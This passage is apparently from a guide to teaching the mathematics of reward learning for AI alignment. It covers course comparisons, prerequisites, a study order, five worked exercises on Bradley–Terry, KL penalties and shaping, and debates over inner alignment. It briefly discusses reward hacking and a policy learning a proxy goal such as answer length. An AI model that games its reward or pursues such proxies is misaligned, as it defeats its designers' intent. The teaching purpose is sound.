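The gap in coverage of social choice is striking, since anyone who fits one reward to many people's comparisons is already using a voting rule, though lecturers may go beyond their listed topics. Northwestern's doctoral course *Preference Aggregation for AI Alignment* is entirely about combining preferences. Stanford's course covers Arrow's theorem and the Borda count in a single session. Its textbook has two chapters on whose preferences count and how to combine them, but Stanford's *Teaching Materials* list problem sets only for the four chapters before those.

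### Which mathematics, and for what

| Tool | Results that need it | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Linear algebra and convexity | The corridor task; the linear program that finds a reward; STARC distance; why almost every pair of rewards is hackable | Second undergraduate course: projections, convex sets, linear programming |
| Probability and maximum likelihood | The Bradley–Terry fit and when it is infinite; Boltzmann rationality; heavy-tailed errors | First course in probability, with some multivariable calculus |
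| Information theory | The best policy under a KL penalty; direct preference optimisation; how much information a safe reward needs | Entropy, KL divergence and mutual information, which take about a week |
| Markov decision processes | Visit counts; potential shaping; what behaviour reveals about a reward | Geometric series and the equations for a state's value; hidden states for assistance games |
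| Learning theory | Coverage and pessimism; the accuracy bound based on margin and connectivity | Graduate course: concentration inequalities |
| Game theory and social choice | The off-switch game; the Borda count; Arrow's theorem; Nash learning and its distortion | The minimax theorem; otherwise mostly careful reasoning about small examples |

Only the fifth row requires a graduate course, and one useful result in that row, the bound on regret in terms of a reward model's error, needs only the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The courses require similar preparation. The Harvard course requires proofs, probability, information theory and basic machine learning, while the Fields course has no formal prerequisites. A prospective applicant to the Iliad Intensive listed two calculus courses, one probability course, and self-taught linear algebra and real analysis, and an organiser replied that this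 would probably have been enough for the April group.

### An order of study

Markov decision processes can wait until halfway through the course, because a chatbot answering one prompt takes only one step. This suggests the following order:

1. Expected utility for lotteries over three outcomes. Students learn what it means for a number to represent preferences, and which changes to the number make no difference.
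2. The Bradley–Terry model for one prompt, including what comparisons cannot determine.
3. The KL penalty and direct preference optimisation. The second method substitutes the best penalised policy into the Bradley–Terry loss, so it needs both.
4. Overoptimisation, heavy tails and coverage, still with one prompt. Several of these results use KL divergence to measure how far a policy has moved.
5. Markov decision processes, followed by the corridor task, potential shaping, distances between rewards and hackability. All of these rely on visit counts.
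6. Mistaken demonstrators and assistance games. Shaping explains why a small error about someone's discount factor can badly distort the inferred reward, and an assistance game combines a decision process with a model of human choice.

Social choice can be taught any time after the second step. A course with only two weeks for specifying objectives could teach the first three steps and the example of a 60–40 vote in which the majority's favourite gets the second-highest reward.

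Starting with the axioms is a teaching choice, since logistic regression works without them. Nathan Lambert's online course on RLHF covers them after the algorithms. In the lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, he argues that essentially none of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions hold in RLHF. Besides the drift and framing effects mentioned in the background section, preferences can be intransitive, and they have many dimensions that a reward model reduces to one number. Students who already know the axioms can work out which conclusion each failure undermines. The UMass course also uses a different order, teaching imitation and inverse reinforcement learning first and RLHF in the twelfth session. This suits students interested in robots, which have to act over many steps.

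### Five exercises

1. People compare A with B 40 times, and A wins 30. They compare C with D 40 times, and C wins 30. Find all the Bradley–Terry rewards that maximise the likelihood. Now add one comparison, in which B beats C, and show that there is no longer a finite estimate. What is the smallest number of further comparisons that could restore one?

2. Two designers have the same reference policy and the same β, but different rewards for the responses to a prompt. Their best policies under the KL penalty are π₁ and π₂. Show that the best policy for the average of their rewards gives each response y a probability proportional to √(π₁(y) π₂(y)). Find an example in which this policy's favourite response is neither designer's favourite.

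3. A prompt has two possible responses, which make up shares p and 1 − p of the training data. A reward model has a root-mean-square error of e on these data. A policy always gives the response with the higher learned reward, or the worse response if the learned rewards are equal. Show that its regret is at most e/√(p(1 − p)), and find a reward model for which it is exactly that.

4. A beats B by a margin of a, B beats C by b, and C beats A by c, where all three margins are positive. Find the Nash policy. Then, assuming that people compare every pair equally often, find margins for which the response with the highest Bradley–Terry reward is the one that the Nash policy gives least often.

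5. An environment has three states, s₀, s₁ and s₂. Reward R is 1 if a particular action in s₀ leads to s₁, 1/2 if it leads to s₂, and 0 for every other transition, including staying in the same state. Reward R′ is the same with the 1 and the 1/2 swapped. Prove that R and R′ rank all policies in the same order whatever the transition probabilities are, but that no combination of potential shaping and positive scaling turns R into R′. Why is this consistent with Ng and colleagues' proof that only potential shaping is always safe to add?

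In the first exercise, one more comparison is enough if C or D beats A or B. The policies (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) solve the second. In the third, the worst reward model overrates the worse response and underrates the better one, with the larger error on whichever response is rarer in the data. If p is 1%, the regret can be about ten times e.

The Nash policy in the fourth exercise gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to b, c and a. With a = 0.5, b = 0.1 and c = 0.2, it answers A only one time in eight, although A has the highest fitted reward. A's large win over B raises its reward, but the Nash policy answers B only a quarter of the time, so that win counts for little.

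In the last exercise, the expected reward for the action in s₀ is positive under both R and R′, so both rank policies by how often they take that action. The exception is when the action can lead to neither s₁ nor s₂, and then every policy has a return of 0 under both. Shaping adds γΦ(s) − Φ(s) to the reward for staying in state s, and since that reward must remain 0, Φ is 0 everywhere and shaping changes nothing. Scaling alone would have to halve one of R's values and double the other, which a single factor can't do. Ng and colleagues' theorem covers additions that are safe for every true reward, whereas the difference between R′ and R is safe only for some.

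### How much of the course should be about objectives?

*The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, by Joar Skalse, argues that the theory of objectives is central and tractable. A chess program that only imitates people can become slightly better than them by combining their best moves, but inventing entirely new strategies takes something like reward maximisation. Skalse therefore expects that people will at some point have to give a powerful system a reward to optimise in an open-ended setting, and wants guarantees that rest on explicit assumptions. In 2025, Skalse thought that a "mathematical theory of outer alignment" (how to give a system the right objective) could take one to three years to develop with a bit more attention, even without AI proof assistants. If reward learning fails, Skalse expects the same research to show exactly why.

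On this view, a course should spend at least as much time on objectives as UMass does, and most of that time should go to the last two steps of the order above. Tractability is a weaker reason to think the subject is important, but it is also a good reason to teach it in a course like the one at the Fields Institute, where the grade depends on a research project that should contribute something new.

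One objection is that a trained system may not pursue its training objective. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reinforcement learning does not, in general, produce systems that try to maximise reward. In the policy-gradient methods that Turner discusses, the reward determines how strongly each update reinforces a response, and the policy need not represent the reward at all. Suppose that in every training example the correct answer is also the longest. A policy that looks for correct answers and one that looks for long answers then earn the same reward, so the reward can't determine which of them training produces. The two policies will behave differently when the correct answer isn't the longest. Skalse accepts that reward theory does little to solve this problem, known as inner alignment, and that inner alignment may be a bigger problem than specifying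 the objective.

The objection affects some theorems much more than others. Hackability and STARC distance concern the returns policies earn, regardless of what happens inside the system. Gao and colleagues measured overoptimisation directly, so their results don't depend on the system's motives either. But the off-switch game assumes that the robot chooses whatever it expects to be best for the human. A lecturer who takes Turner's view should point out this assumption wherever it appears, and include training dynamics and interpretability in the course. The Fields course already has three weeks on deep learning theory and the internal representations of networks. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals*, a less mathematical reading group at MIT, has one unit on outer alignment and one on inner alignment.

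*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, criticises treating preferences as basic, whether as an account of what people value, a way of finding out what they value, or the standard a system should meet. Slides from another Stanford course include discussion questions on the paper, such as what it means for values to be incommensurable. They also present the paper's alternative, which is to align a system with standards appropriate to its social role. A syllabus based on this alternative would cover what a system is for before how to fit its reward. Lionel Levine, who has taught a course on mathematics for AI safety at Cornell, asked in a 2023 talk, *Math (education) for AI safety*, how teachers can encourage mathematics students to wrestle with the ethics of the technology they may go on to build.

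This objection also calls for extra mathematics. Suppose one policy scores 4 for safety and 0 for speed, another scores 0 and 4, and a person can't say which is better. If the person were indifferent, raising the first policy's safety score to 4.1 would make them prefer it. If the two values are incommensurable, they may still be unable to choose. No single utility can represent this, but a pair of utilities can, if the person prefers one policy to another only when both utilities rank it higher. For example, suppose one utility counts safety double and the other counts speed double. The first policy then scores 8 and 4 and the second scores 4 and 8, so the utilities rank them in opposite orders. The improvement raises the first policy's scores to 8.2 and 4.1, which leaves both rankings unchanged.

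Asking people to choose between the original two policies wouldn't distinguish those who are indifferent from those who can't compare them, because both might choose at random. Asking again after the small improvement could, so students could test for incommensurable values in a class project.
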